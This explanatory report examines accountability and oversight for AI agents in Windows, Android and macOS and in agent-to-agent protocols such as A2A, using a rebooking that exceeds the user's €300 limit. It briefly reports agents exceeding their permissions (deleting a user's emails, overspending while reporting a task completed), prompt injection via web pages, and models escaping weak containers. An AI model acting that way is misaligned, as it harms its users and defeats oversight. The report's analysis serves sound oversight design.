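# Accountability and oversight for AI agents that run inside operating systems and message one another

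## Background: agents in the operating system and the parties behind them

An AI agent is a large language model combined with software that lets it plan a task, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. Microsoft, Google and Apple now build such agents into the operating systems of laptops and phones, where they can open applications, read files and send requests to other companies' agents. The person who gave the original instruction may see only the first step that follows. This raises concerns about accountability and human oversight. Accountability is the ability to establish whether an action broke the rules and who must answer for it. Human oversight is people's ability to see what agents do, understand it and intervene, preferably before any damage is done.

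### From chatbot to agent

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a study that the research organisation Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, divides an agent into a language model, a harness and a scaffold. The harness is the software that runs a loop, turning the model's output into an action, such as a request to a website, and turning the outcome back into input for the model. It may also pause the loop until a person approves the next step. The scaffold is further software that extends what the model can do, for example with a memory, tools or a view of the screen. A system without the loop is not an agent in this sense, even if its answers are good. Saying that an agent "plans" does not imply human-like understanding, only that it produces output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it.

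Gradient Institute's announcement, *New report examines risks and controls for AI agents*, contrasts agents with chatbots, which answer and then wait for the user. If someone asks how to rebook a flight, a chatbot gives instructions, while an agent searches for seats, finds the morning flight full, tries the afternoon one and fills in the form.

That flexibility is the point of the product, but it also makes accountability hard. Nobody writes down the agent's steps in advance, so they can be looked up afterwards only if the system kept a record. The models are also unreliable in ways that Reid and colleagues describe as still difficult to characterise. They fabricate answers, lose track of a task over long contexts and react to small changes in the wording of a request.

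### What changes inside the operating system

An agent can run as an ordinary application with access to little beyond its own window, but one built into the operating system can have much broader access. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025 Windows at the frontier of work* (2025) previewed Windows features that let agents carry out tasks across apps, files and system functions, and described the aim as making agents part of the operating system experience. A task like "move my trip to Thursday" needs this access because the booking is in the mailbox, the free days are in the calendar and the card number is stored elsewhere.

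The agent can also work unattended. Microsoft's support page *Experimental Agentic Features* describes a contained workspace in which agents complete tasks in the background while the user does something else, so by design the user is not watching.

Agents can act with the access their users grant them, so their mistakes can go beyond the wrong text a chatbot might produce. Reid and colleagues cite a case in which OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, deleted all the emails of Meta's alignment director. Windows gives each agent an account separate from the user's, which helps to tell the two apart on the machine. But the agent's access still comes from the user, and a company that receives a request may have no easy way to tell whether a person or an agent sent it.

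### Ana's trip

Suppose Ana needs to reschedule a trip. She tells agent A, the assistant in her laptop, to rebook it for at most €300. A contacts agent B, which belongs to a travel company. B finds a seat and passes the payment to agent C, which belongs to a payment firm. C charges Ana €480, which is €180 over her limit.

Four parties stand behind this chain: Ana, the company that made her laptop's operating system, the travel company and the payment firm. Their roles overlap, and a few terms keep them apart:

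- A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts.
- A *provider* supplies an agent or the model inside it.
- A *deployer* puts an agent to use and sets its permissions.
- A *platform vendor* makes the operating system in which an agent runs.

Ana is A's principal, and the platform vendor is also A's provider. B handles Ana's request but acts for the travel company, which is its principal and deployer and has its own interest in what she pays. The travel company may have bought B from a specialist supplier or built it on another company's model, so a provider not named on the booking may also be involved. The same goes for C.

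Who deployed A is less obvious. On a work laptop, the deployer would normally be the employer, whose IT department decides what the assistant may access. On a personal laptop, it is arguably Ana, since she switched the assistant on and agreed to its requests for access, although that is a lot of responsibility for someone who only wanted to change a ticket.

The passing of a task, and of authority to carry it out, from Ana to A and from one agent to the next is *delegation*, and the whole sequence up to the charge is an *agent chain*. The limit of €300 had to survive every step of it. It could have got lost in several places:

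- A may have sent B the dates and left out the limit.
- A may have sent the limit, and B may have read it as the fare before taxes and fees. Reid and colleagues describe this kind of failure between companies: both agents use the same word, each acts on its own reading, and neither detects a problem.
- B may have sent C nothing except a card and an amount, in which case C had no limit to exceed.
- Someone may have planted an instruction in a web page that A or B read on the way.
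- Ana may have approved €480 in a dialogue box without reading it.

Her card statement looks the same in all five cases. The party at fault does not.

### What happened, who caused it, who must answer

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) starts with a similar case inside a company. An agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. Someone then has to find out what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Nian and colleagues argue that none of these questions can be answered confidently for most deployed agent systems, because their records leave out retries, approvals and handoffs between agents, and little prevents anyone from altering them later.

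Ana's policy is simple, a ceiling of €300, but assigning responsibility is difficult. Reid and colleagues distinguish two senses of being "responsible". *Causal attribution* means finding which agent and which step caused an outcome, for instance that B left the limit out of its message to C. *Principal attribution* means finding the person or organisation behind that agent.

An investigator might establish which agent made an error but not whom it was working for, because several clients shared one account. Ana is more likely to have the opposite problem. She knows which travel company she dealt with but cannot tell whether its agent or her own lost the €300.

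Nian and colleagues describe responsibility in real systems as a chain that can run from the user to the agent, to an add-on skill the agent loaded, to a tool, to an outside service, sometimes with a human approval in the middle. A log that names only the last link is of limited use. The chain also has to end with a person or a company, since, as Reid and colleagues point out, nobody can sanction an AI system or hold it answerable. Dismissal and liability deter employees and firms but have no effect on a program.

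Three similar words need separating here, and Nian and colleagues do it well:

- *Accountability* is the goal. An auditor can determine whether the system followed the rules and can assign responsibility if it did not.
- *Auditability* is a property of the system. It leaves enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible, for which they set out five conditions that a record must meet.
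- *Auditing* is the work of reconstructing what the system did, checking it against the rules and assigning responsibility.

For Ana, auditing would mean that someone obtains and compares the records of A, B and C. Auditability determines whether there are records to compare, and engineers at three companies settled that long beforehand. Accountability would mean finding, for example, that B dropped the limit and that the travel company must answer for it.

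The central claim of *Auditable Agents* is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Given those definitions, this is nearly true by construction, because no one can assign responsibility on evidence that does not exist. Ana could still get her money back when the records are poor, since a law or a contract could oblige the payment firm to refund her whoever made the mistake. But the refund would shift the loss without showing anyone which agent to repair, and the next customer could lose €180 in the same way.

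### Three tiers of common rules

How much anyone can find out or put right depends heavily on the governance the parties share. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum common governance between any two interacting agents.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Basis of trust | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation, which runs every agent | It knows where each agent comes from | Help-desk agents that sort and resolve staff requests inside a company |
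| Federated governance | Several organisations under shared rules, which they agree among themselves or accept from a mediator | The shared framework | Sellers' pricing agents in an online marketplace |
| Open environment | No common authority | Verification, or none at all | An agent that meets an unknown agent on the public web |

They compare the federated tier to a flight from Sydney to Singapore. The flight involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems, but it is still routine because an international framework specifies what everyone must do. An open environment has no such framework, and they advise organisations to treat every counterparty there as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems at first.

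A personal device does not fit neatly into one tier. If A splits its work among helper agents from the same vendor, that part resembles singular governance, although the vendor governs the agents and Ana only uses the result. Agents from other software makers on the same laptop are closer to the federated tier, with the vendor's platform terms as the shared rules.

The step from A to B could be in either the federated or the open tier. Reid and colleagues count customers' agents as federated when the customer is authenticated, has agreed to the business's terms and can be relied on to keep them; an unauthenticated customer's agent belongs to the open tier. So it matters whether A signed in to Ana's travel account or came across B on the web. B and C presumably work under a contract between their companies. A and C may have no agreement with each other, yet C needs to respect Ana's limit.

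Reid and colleagues stress that, for an organisation, the tier depends on where it decides to deploy the agent and has little to do with the agent's capability. The tier can also change without anyone deciding, when a counterparty supplies a link and the agent follows it out of the governed environment. Companies have staff responsible for considering this risk, but consumers, the study observes, approve their own use of agents whether or not they have considered it.

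The study assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in an interaction, which limits how far its advice applies. It treats personal agents as customers arriving at a company's service desk and does not directly analyse dealings between consumers' agents. Ana's rebooking is within scope because companies run B and C, but it would not be if A had bought the ticket from another traveller's agent.

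Even within scope, much of the advice assumes that the deployer is an organisation. Examples include naming an owner for every agent and capping how many approvals one reviewer handles. A household has no staff for this, so on a private laptop the platform vendor is probably the only party that could build in equivalent safeguards.

### How common connected agents are

Chains as long as Ana's appear to be unusual so far. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent start-ups, and found in mid-2026 that companies had many agents but rarely connected them deliberately. The main exception was programming, where a coding agent starts several worker agents and divides the task among them. In some customer-service systems, a routing agent passes a query to a specialist agent, and usually only one agent is active at a time.

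In dealings between companies, one side was often still human. For example, Pactum's agents negotiate for Walmart, while people negotiate for the suppliers. These are impressions from a selection of firms, not a count.

Surveys give higher numbers, though they use looser measures. Deloitte's *Path to agentic transformation* covers 501 leaders at US organisations, surveyed between April and June 2026. Fifteen per cent reported scaled, orchestrated use of multiple agents, 43% were expanding agents across functions, and 42% were still testing or had a few deployments. Every organisation was at least piloting agents, so these shares must be lower among all US companies. Only a quarter of the leaders expected agents to coordinate across functions within two years, while 58% expected it within four.

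Salesforce, which sells agents and the software that links them, surveyed 1,050 enterprise IT leaders and reported an average of 12 agents per organisation, half of them working in isolation. This implies that the other half belong to some multi-agent system, which is hard to reconcile with "rare" unless simple handoffs count, as they may well do. Neither survey measures how often agents of different companies interact.

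A more direct measurement suggests that few agents are publicly visible. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that agents use to find one another and exchange tasks, and an agent that uses it can advertise itself in a public file called an Agent Card. For *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains for these files and found 310 valid ones, about one for every 116,000 domains. The method misses agents that companies connect privately, so 310 is a minimum for A2A and can't be used to estimate private traffic. The result does suggest that an agent on a laptop would not yet find many unfamiliar agents to deal with over A2A.

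Connections from agents to tools have grown much faster. *Model Context Protocol* (MCP) is an open protocol that links an agent to tools and data. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) tracked downloads of 177,436 MCP tools over 16 months and found that the share of downloads going to tools that make changes, rather than only read data, rose from 27% to 65%. Downloads don't measure how much the tools are used, but the shift toward tools that make changes is fairly clear.

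None of these figures includes cases like Ana's, where a private person's agent triggers the agents of two companies. Agents can already make the payment in such a chain. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay started in Australia in January 2026 and lets some Commonwealth Bank and Westpac cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases. The merchant, the merchant's bank and the card issuer can each tell that an agent, not the cardholder, carried out the transaction.

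## How operating systems confine agents and separate their actions from the user's

Operating systems have long separated the users of a shared computer by giving each an account. A program normally runs under the account of whoever started it. That account determines which files the program can open, and the system records the account's name in its logs. This works well enough for a word processor, which does little without the user's input. But an agent chooses its own steps, and if it runs under the user's account, the system treats every step as the user's.

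### What goes missing under the user's own account

Ana may have approved the €480 in a dialogue box without reading it, or A may have clicked the button. If A runs under Ana's account, the laptop may well record the same details in both cases, namely Ana's account, the time and the button. Neither Ana nor the travel company can then show whether she saw the dialogue.

Microsoft's first security goal for agents on Windows, "non-repudiation", addresses this problem. People should be able to observe everything an agent does and distinguish it from what the user did. That keeps Ana from having to answer for A's click or blaming A for her own.

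Running an agent in the user's account weakens access limits as well as records. Unless the system limits individual programs in some other way, the agent can open whatever the user can open. An agent with its own account starts with little access, and the user grants it more. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) compares granting this access to sharing a folder with a relative or colleague who uses the same PC.

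A user and an agent on the same desktop share the clipboard, keyboard and mouse. Separate desktops make it harder for a malicious program to trick the user with a fake window or to send clicks that other programs treat as the user's.

A separate account can show that A clicked, but not whether Ana had told A to accept €480. It also makes no difference outside the machine, because a travel company that A signs in to sees only Ana's login.

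### Windows: the agent as a second user

Of the three vendors, Microsoft has gone furthest in treating an agent as another user of the machine. An administrator must first turn on a setting called "Experimental agentic features", which is off by default and applies to everyone who uses the device. Windows can then create a separate account for each agent, with a standard user's rights and without administrator rights. A trusted source must also have signed the agent's software, so that Microsoft can block an agent that turns out to be malicious or badly behaved.

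Copilot Actions, Microsoft's agent for everyday tasks, works in what Microsoft calls the agent workspace, a Windows session with its own desktop. It opens apps there and clicks, types and scrolls as a person would, with only a limited view of what the user is doing. Microsoft preferred a session to a full virtual machine (a simulated second computer) because a session is more efficient for common operations. Because of this separation, people who tried to shut down their PC during a Copilot task could get a warning that someone else was still using it.

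Inside the workspace, the agent can use any app available to all users and any folder that every account on the machine can open. Its access to the user's own files is limited to six folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first builds, turning on the setting gave the agent read and write access to all six, and the only way to limit this was to turn the feature off. In December 2025, Microsoft added a settings page for each agent with three choices: always allow, ask every time, or never allow.

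Each choice appears to apply to all six folders. To let A get one ticket from Downloads, Ana would also have to give it access to Documents, where many people keep tax returns and passport scans. Microsoft's own principles ask for privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound", but a standing permission for six folders has no time limit and covers more than the task needs.

The user can follow the agent's progress and take over at any time. Microsoft says only that Copilot Actions "may" ask for approval before sensitive actions, so Ana could not count on being asked before A committed her to €480. Agent accounts and the workspace were still in preview for members of the Windows Insider test programme when Microsoft last updated its documentation, in December 2025.

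Six months later the company offered a more general tool to the developers of other agents. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), a kit with which a developer specifies what an agent may touch and Windows enforces the limits while it runs. An agent often writes code on the spot and runs it at once, so there is no finished program for anyone to inspect beforehand. The rules can stay the same while the barrier around the agent gets stronger:

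- *Process isolation* draws a boundary around a program inside the user's own environment and blocks files and network domains that the rules don't allow. It is fast, which suits coding agents, and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent already uses it. Microsoft announced it as an early preview.
- *Session isolation* gives the agent its own session and account, away from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. This is also an early preview, and the first release supports only sessions without an interactive desktop.
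- *Micro-virtual machines* would put the agent on a small simulated computer, with the hardware helping to keep it apart from the rest of the system. Microsoft wants them for riskier work because language models are getting better at escaping from weaker containers. They were only on the roadmap in June 2026, as were containers for Linux tools.
- *Windows 365 for Agents* moves the agent off the laptop altogether and onto a PC in Microsoft's cloud. Companies can already buy it, although MXC support is still to come.

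Windows gives an isolated session either a local identity or one from Entra, Microsoft's identity service for organisations, and attributes all activity from the container to that identity. Microsoft doesn't promise this for process isolation, which runs within the user's environment. A developer could therefore confine an agent quite tightly, limiting the damage it can do, but still leave it acting under the user's identity, which would make it harder to establish afterwards that the agent was responsible.

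Organisations benefit considerably more from this than private users do. An employer can require isolation for a particular agent and set its file access centrally. Agent 365, Microsoft's management service, can also find agents that staff have installed on their own PCs, starting with OpenClaw. For agents on cloud PCs, Microsoft describes a trail that security teams can follow from the user's original request to the resulting actions. Microsoft also resets each cloud PC after every session so that no passwords or access tokens remain. If Ana ran A on a private laptop, A would have a local identity, but no security team would review its actions.

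### Android: one app at a time

Android has always isolated apps from one another, rather than users, by giving each app its own identity in the system and its own private storage. An agent on a phone is also an app, and it is useful only if it can get other apps to do things. Google has built two ways for it to do this, which *The Intelligent OS* (McCullough, 2026) describes for developers.

*AppFunctions* lets app developers describe certain functions of their apps so that an agent can find and call them. If the user of a Samsung phone asks Gemini, Google's assistant, for pictures of her cat, Gemini finds the right function in Samsung's Gallery app, calls it and displays the photos. The function runs on the phone. McCullough compares the design to MCP, which does something similar for tools on servers. By February 2026, Gemini could use calendar, notes and task apps this way on devices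 from several manufacturers, though Google still described the work as early and in beta.

Most apps offer no such functions, so Google also has Gemini operate apps through their screens. Gemini opens the app, reads the screen and taps the buttons, so the developer doesn't have to write any code. Google began previewing this in February on Samsung's Galaxy S26 and some Pixel 10 phones, for selected food delivery, grocery and ride-hailing apps in the United States and Korea.

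AppFunctions and screen automation probably leave very different evidence. A function call has a name and values, so a travel app's "rebook" function could require a maximum price and refuse a €480 booking that exceeds it. With screen automation, the price limit exists only in Gemini's working context. The app receives a series of taps and may be unable to distinguish them from the user's. AppFunctions also let the developer decide what an agent may do, whereas screen automation can work without the developer's involvement.

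Google confines the second method to a virtual window. Sameer Samat, the head of Android, explained that Gemini and the app the user has designated share this window, which the user can minimise, and that Gemini can't leave it to use other apps (Sharma, 2026, *Google shares more details about Android Halo and how it'll work*). This is a tighter boundary than Microsoft's six folders, at least for a task that needs only one app.

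According to Google's *Android's Agentic Future*, Gemini also needs the user's permission for each app, and it starts automating only when the user tells it to. Google promised that a settings page for turning automation on in individual apps would arrive "later this year". Google has also designed Gemini to require confirmation before a purchase, a firmer commitment than Microsoft's "may". The user can choose "View progress" to watch the task, or take over by hand. If the user switches to another app, a small notification stays at the top of the screen and can't be dismissed while Gemini is working.

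Screen automation has since left the preview stage. Financial Express' *Google November 2026 Pixel Drop* (2026) reported that Google brought it to the Pixel 10 series in November 2026. Until then, only the Pixel 11 had the full set of features. Kumari's *Gemini Intelligence expands to India with support for devices beyond Pixels* also lists several Samsung phones and a Motorola model, with India, the UK and Japan as new markets. Availability still depends on the device, the country and the app.

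Tools for monitoring agents have arrived more slowly. In May 2026, Google showed Android Halo, a permanent place in the status bar where an agent can report progress, ask a question or request approval. FutureFive's *Google previews Android Halo for AI agents on Android* (2026) quotes Samat's promise of a launch later in the year, with a programming interface so that other companies' agents can use it. Halo had not appeared by the end of August, and GoogleWatchBlog's *Android & Pixel* (2026), which reviews Google's early December updates, does not list it among the highlights. This report therefore treats Halo as announced but not confirmed as released. Halo will depend on agents to describe their own work correctly, because they supply the updates.

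Mehta (2026), in *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision*, found a page called "Agents" in the privacy settings of an August test version of Android. The page was empty, but its description mentions agents that can access information or take actions within apps, and the wording suggests that it will cover more than Google's own agents. TecnoAndroid's *Android 17 QPR2 in rilascio* (2026) reported that Google released the finished update in November, but only the test version is confirmed to contain the page.

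Google has also promised to extend Android's Privacy Dashboard with a history of which AI assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. Mehta reported in August that this had not been released either. As described, the history would help Ana a little if A ran on her phone. It would show that A had opened the travel app, but apparently not what A agreed to there. If she first noticed the €480 charge on her card statement at the end of the month, the 24-hour window would have closed several weeks earlier.

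### Apple: permissions for other companies' agents

Apple, too, gives its own assistant a different route into apps from the one it gives other assistants. Its assistant, Siri AI, reaches other apps through a framework called App Intents. Much as with AppFunctions, developers choose which actions their app offers to the system, and the assistant calls those actions by name.

This opening to outside apps was still in testing at the start of December 2026. It dates to the test versions of early November (Hardy, *Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta*, 2026), and the third public test version was out on 1 December (MacRumors, *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available*, 2026). AppleInsider expected the final release later that month (*iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available*, 2026). Siri AI is not available at all to iPhone owners in Europe. Multiplayer.it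 attributes this to restrictions connected with the EU's Digital Markets Act (*Disponibile la beta 3 di iOS 27.3*).

Other companies' agents on a Mac have relied on much blunter permissions, the best known of which is Full Disk Access. As Shivam (2026) explains in *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink*, a user grants it by adding an app to a list in the system settings. The app can then read all files on the computer, including data from Mail, Messages and Safari, as well as backups. No app can grant itself this access, so the user always makes a deliberate choice. But an agent can interpret what it reads and act on it, rather than just copy files as a backup program does.

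People can easily disagree about what a user has allowed an agent to do. A technology journalist said that Muse, an agent from Meta, had read private messages without clear permission. Meta replied that Muse can read messages only after users enable both Full Disk Access and a separate connection to Messages. If Meta is right, the journalist had enabled both and was still surprised that Muse read the messages.

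Apple published a notice to developers on 2 October 2026, a few days after the controversy, without mentioning Muse. Apple said that some developers were using Full Disk Access in ways that exposed files, mail, messages and browsing history without users fully understanding the risk, and that more autonomous agents would make this worse. In future, users would be able to grant such access only "with very explicit user action" (quoted in Moren, 2026, *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*).

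The notice also described Full Disk Access as a concession to backup apps. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called that nonsense after finding launchers, text utilities, Apple's own image editor and a football game among the apps with this permission on a single laptop. Voorhees still thought Apple's worry about agents was well founded.

The details followed on 16 November with the second test version of macOS 27.3. In macOS 27.2 a single switch, "Device Control and Data Access", let an app send email, record the screen, monitor the keyboard and control any other app. Apple has split it into "Accessibility", which is meant for assistive technology, and "System & App Protection Override", which is for programs that automate other programs, including most agents. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*,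 passes on the example of a user who lets an app control Mail but not Messages. Users can also limit an app's Full Disk Access to chosen folders.

Users can also make an app ask for permission every time. If they choose the full override instead, the app can control the whole Mac, capture every keystroke, and see every window, including those in the background. Viticci (2026) quotes these warnings from Apple's support document in *macOS 27.3's Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared* and expects experienced users to click straight through them.

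An indicator appears in the menu bar while one app controls another under the override. Early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss it, and someone soon found a command that hides it. *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Apple's permission changes apply only to new requests, so an agent that already had broad access keeps it. Makers of backup and assistive apps can apply for an exemption.

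The weak point of Apple's controls may be how clearly they are explained. In *System & App Protection Override* (2026), the Mac developer Michael Tsai couldn't match Apple's notice to the settings on the screen, and observed that the "Accessibility" page still says that apps can control other apps as if they were the user. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, had the opposite complaint, that even a Mac with no private data on it can't run an agent unattended because the system keeps showing prompts.

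None of these changes gives an agent its own account. The permission applies to the app, which still runs inside the user's session. macOS 27.3 can therefore stop A from opening Messages, but if A is allowed to control the browser, websites will still attribute its actions to Ana.

### The three systems side by side

| | Windows | Android | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | Own account for each agent (preview); local or Entra identity with session isolation (early preview) | The agent has its own app identity but acts through the user's logins in other apps | None announced; permissions attach to the app |
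| Scope of access | Six user folders and shared apps (preview); rules set by the developer or employer (early preview) | Apps the user allows, inside a closed window (shipped on some phones) | Actions that apps declare for Siri AI; chosen apps and folders for other agents (both in beta) |
| Visible indicator | Progress view with takeover (preview) | Notification and live view (shipped); Halo (announced) | Menu bar indicator when one app controls another (beta) |
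| Stored history | Activity attributed to the agent's identity (early preview); a tamper-evident log is a stated principle | 24-hour list of assistants and the apps they used (announced) | None among the 27.3 permission changes |
| Third-party agents | Those whose developers adopt MXC; OpenClaw is an early example | Halo interface (announced); "Agents" page (seen empty in beta) | Covered by the new permissions, while Siri AI is outside them |

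Apple's critics have their best argument in the last row. Viticci has some sympathy for the view that Apple gains from frightening people away from rival agents, because Siri AI has comparable access to a Mac without going through the same dialogues or appearing in the Full Disk Access list. Viticci still prefers the new system, since a user who distrusts Meta or OpenAI can now confine their agents to one folder. The difference still matters for accountability, because a user who checks that list to see what can read her files won't find Apple's built-in assistant there.

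### The objection that agents dissolve the walls between apps

Some critics think finer permissions don't address the main problem. At the SXSW conference in March 2025, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the encrypted messenger Signal, gave the example of an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets, enters the date in a calendar and tells the user's friends. The agent needs access to the browser, a payment card, the calendar and the messages. Whittaker argued that this amounts to something like root permission, the unlimited access of a system's administrator, and that the agent would have to read the data unencrypted and would probably send it to a server for processing. Whittaker described this as breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system.

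This worries a messaging company in particular because an agent can expose private messages without breaking their encryption. Signal encrypts a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it, but an agent on the recipient's device reads it after decryption, without the sender's consent. Signal had already acted on a related concern in May 2025, when it made its Windows app block screenshots by default to keep messages out of Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly saves images of the screen. It had to use a function intended for copyrighted video because Microsoft offered app makers nothing more suitable.

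Vendors confine agents mostly through system design. Microsoft gives the agent a standard account without administrator rights. Google limits Gemini to one designated app at a time. It also says that it protects the data behind its proactive features in isolated computing environments and has opened key parts of that software to outside auditors. Apple lets users select individual apps, for example Mail but not Messages.

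"Root permission" is too strong a description of these designs, although the full override on a Mac comes close. Whittaker's underlying argument holds up better. People want agents for errands that cross several apps, and Ana's rebooking needs her mail, her calendar and her card. She could grant each permission separately, for a good reason each time, and A would still end up with the combined view that the separation between apps was meant to prevent. A closed window for a single app avoids this only when the task needs no other app.

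### When apps refuse: the Doubao phone

Whittaker's objection concerns users and the people who write to them. App companies have their own objections, and in China they acted on them. In December 2025 ByteDance, TikTok's owner, released a preview of its Doubao assistant on a ZTE phone. The assistant was built into the phone's software and could operate other companies' apps through the screen, for example to compare prices across several shops and place an order.

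Within days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, had logged them out or blocked them from logging in. Alibaba's shopping and payment apps also put up obstacles. Tencent told Chinese media that it had taken no special measures and that the assistant had perhaps triggered existing security checks. That is plausible, since payment apps have good reason to block software that taps the screen by itself, which fraudsters also use. The companies also had a commercial motive, because an assistant that goes straight to the cheapest offer bypasses the advertisements.

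ByteDance replied that the assistant operated apps only after the user had expressly authorised it and left payments and identity checks to the user. It then conceded most of what was in dispute, switching off the assistant's control of WeChat and restricting its use in financial apps, some games and schemes that pay users for activity.

The dispute was about whose permission an agent needs. ByteDance had the phone owner's consent and the phone maker's cooperation, but not the app companies' consent. AppFunctions and App Intents avoid this conflict because a developer has to offer an action before an agent can call it. Google's screen automation uses much the same technique as Doubao's, but Google has so far limited the risk of a similar dispute by starting with a selection of apps. That caution has a downside for users, because an app company that can refuse every agent can also refuse the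 ones that would save its customers money.

Blocking was also a crude remedy. The assistant's taps came from the owner's phone and login, so in practice an app could only accept them as the owner's or lock the owner out. An app that could recognise an agent and check whom it was acting for could let the agent look up prices but require a person to make the payment.

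## How agents find one another and exchange messages

Since the Doubao dispute, WeChat has begun to work with phone assistants over A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) lists it among the first major apps to connect this way with the assistants of Huawei and other Android phone makers. When the user asks the assistant to send a message or start a call, the assistant passes the request to WeChat instead of tapping the screen as if it were the user. The foundation calls this "dual authorization", which presumably means both the user and WeChat must agree.

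Huawei has made A2A the standard link between Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, and the agents inside apps. Celia can hand a long task to an app's agent or request recommendations from it. This is the closest system already in use to Ana's case, in which an assistant in the operating system calls on another company's agent. The survey that found only 310 public Agent Cards would probably have missed these agents, because developers have little reason to list agents inside phone apps on the open web.

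Under what the A2A specification calls "opaque execution", agent A can see what agent B offers and returns, but not B's model, tools, memory or plan. Companies can therefore cooperate without exposing their systems. This opacity also makes failures harder to investigate, because A's records can contain B's messages but not how B arrived at them.

### The Agent Card

An Agent Card is a file in JSON, a text format that programs can read. The company behind an agent publishes the card at a fixed path on its website, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`, so A needs only the travel company's domain name to find B. A can also look B up in a catalogue, or A's developers can supply B's card in advance.

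Agents may search for a partner well before a task begins or during it. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, covers both. An early search gives the vendor time to vet the travel companies that A may use. If A searches only after Ana makes her request, it may have to rely on whatever the card contains.

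The A2A specification requires some fields on the card, including the agent's name, description, version, skills and address, but the field for the organisation that provides the agent is optional. A valid card may therefore not name anyone who is responsible for the agent, although the domain name usually gives a clue.

An agent's skills are described in ordinary prose, with a few tags and sample requests. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), compares the sample requests to product copy because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. A2A has no standard vocabulary for skills and no standard catalogue. One agent may choose another because its language model responded more favourably to that agent's description than to a competitor's.

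### Tasks, messages and artifacts

Once A has found B, the two exchange *messages*. A message has one or more parts, each holding text, a file, a link or structured data. If the request needs more than a quick answer, B creates a *task*, a unit of work with its own ID and a state that B updates. The results, such as a ticket, are called *artifacts*. The A2A specification advises agents to deliver results as artifacts and to keep messages for communication.

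A task can be in one of nine states:

- *Submitted* and *working* mean that B has accepted the request or is dealing with it.
- *Input required* and *authorisation required* mean that B has paused, either for more information or for a credential or someone's approval.
- *Completed*, *failed*, *cancelled* and *rejected* are final.
- *Unspecified* means that the state is unknown.

A task in a final state accepts no more messages. If A notices the €480 only after B has marked the task as completed, A has to start a new task to object.

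A can follow a task in three ways. With polling, A periodically asks B for the task's current state. With streaming, A keeps a connection open and B sends updates over it as they occur. With push notifications, B sends updates to a web address that A has registered. Push notifications suit servers better than laptops, which normally can't receive requests from the internet, so on a laptop A would probably poll or stream unless its vendor ran a server for it.

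If Ana closes her laptop during a stream, A may miss some updates. A can request the task's current state when it reconnects, but B isn't required to keep every message. The specification warns against relying on messages to deliver critical information. If B sent the warning "the fare is now €480" as a status message, A might never receive it.

### The exchange between A and B

Suppose Ana has already signed in to her travel account. A reads B's card, finds a skill for changing bookings and sends the following request. The header of the web request separately carries the credential that shows A may use Ana's account.

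```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-1",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {"text": "Move my trip to Thursday. Pay at most 300 euros in total."},
      {"data": {"maxTotal": 300, "currency": "EUR"}}
    ]
  }
}
```

The first part is for B's language model, and ordinary software can read the second. A2A doesn't define a field for a price limit, so A's developers would have had to invent the name `maxTotal`. In A2A, the role "user" means the side that makes the request, which here is A. Ana may never have seen the message, but someone who finds it in a log under "user" could wrongly assume that she wrote it.

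B creates a task and starts working. It finds two flights on Thursday, changes the state to "input required" and asks which one to book. A can ask Ana or answer from her calendar, and the protocol does not require A to involve her. A replies with the same task ID, and B reserves the afternoon flight.

B now asks C to take the payment. B could first change the task's state to "authorisation required", and A could then pass the request on to Ana. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that the specification deliberately does not define what such a permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. In Ana's case, B doesn't pause for authorisation. C charges the card, and B marks the task as completed and returns a ticket with a receipt for €480.

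"Completed" is B's own assessment. A2A doesn't compare the receipt with the limit, and A could do so only after the money was spent. A also can't see the exchange between B and C. If that exchange also uses A2A, C creates a separate task with its own ID, and nothing in the two IDs links the tasks. An investigator would need B's records to establish that the payment was for Ana's rebooking.

How much Ana sees depends on how the agents involve her. Rosenberg and Jennings (2025) borrow five patterns from call centres in *Framework, Use Cases and Requirements for AI Agent Protocols*. In a *sidebar*, the first agent consults the second out of the user's sight, as A does here. In a *conference*, the user and both agents share one conversation, so Ana would have seen B's price. A can also transfer her to B, with or without introducing them, or relay everything between them. A conference would have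 given her the best chance of stopping the payment, but she would have had to sit through the rebooking, which she wanted to avoid.

### What a signed card proves

A company can sign its Agent Card so that others can detect changes. It puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no spare spaces, so that identical cards produce identical text. It then uses a private key to compute a signature from that text. The receiving agent puts its copy of the card into the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. If anyone has changed even one character of the agent's address on the card, the check fails.

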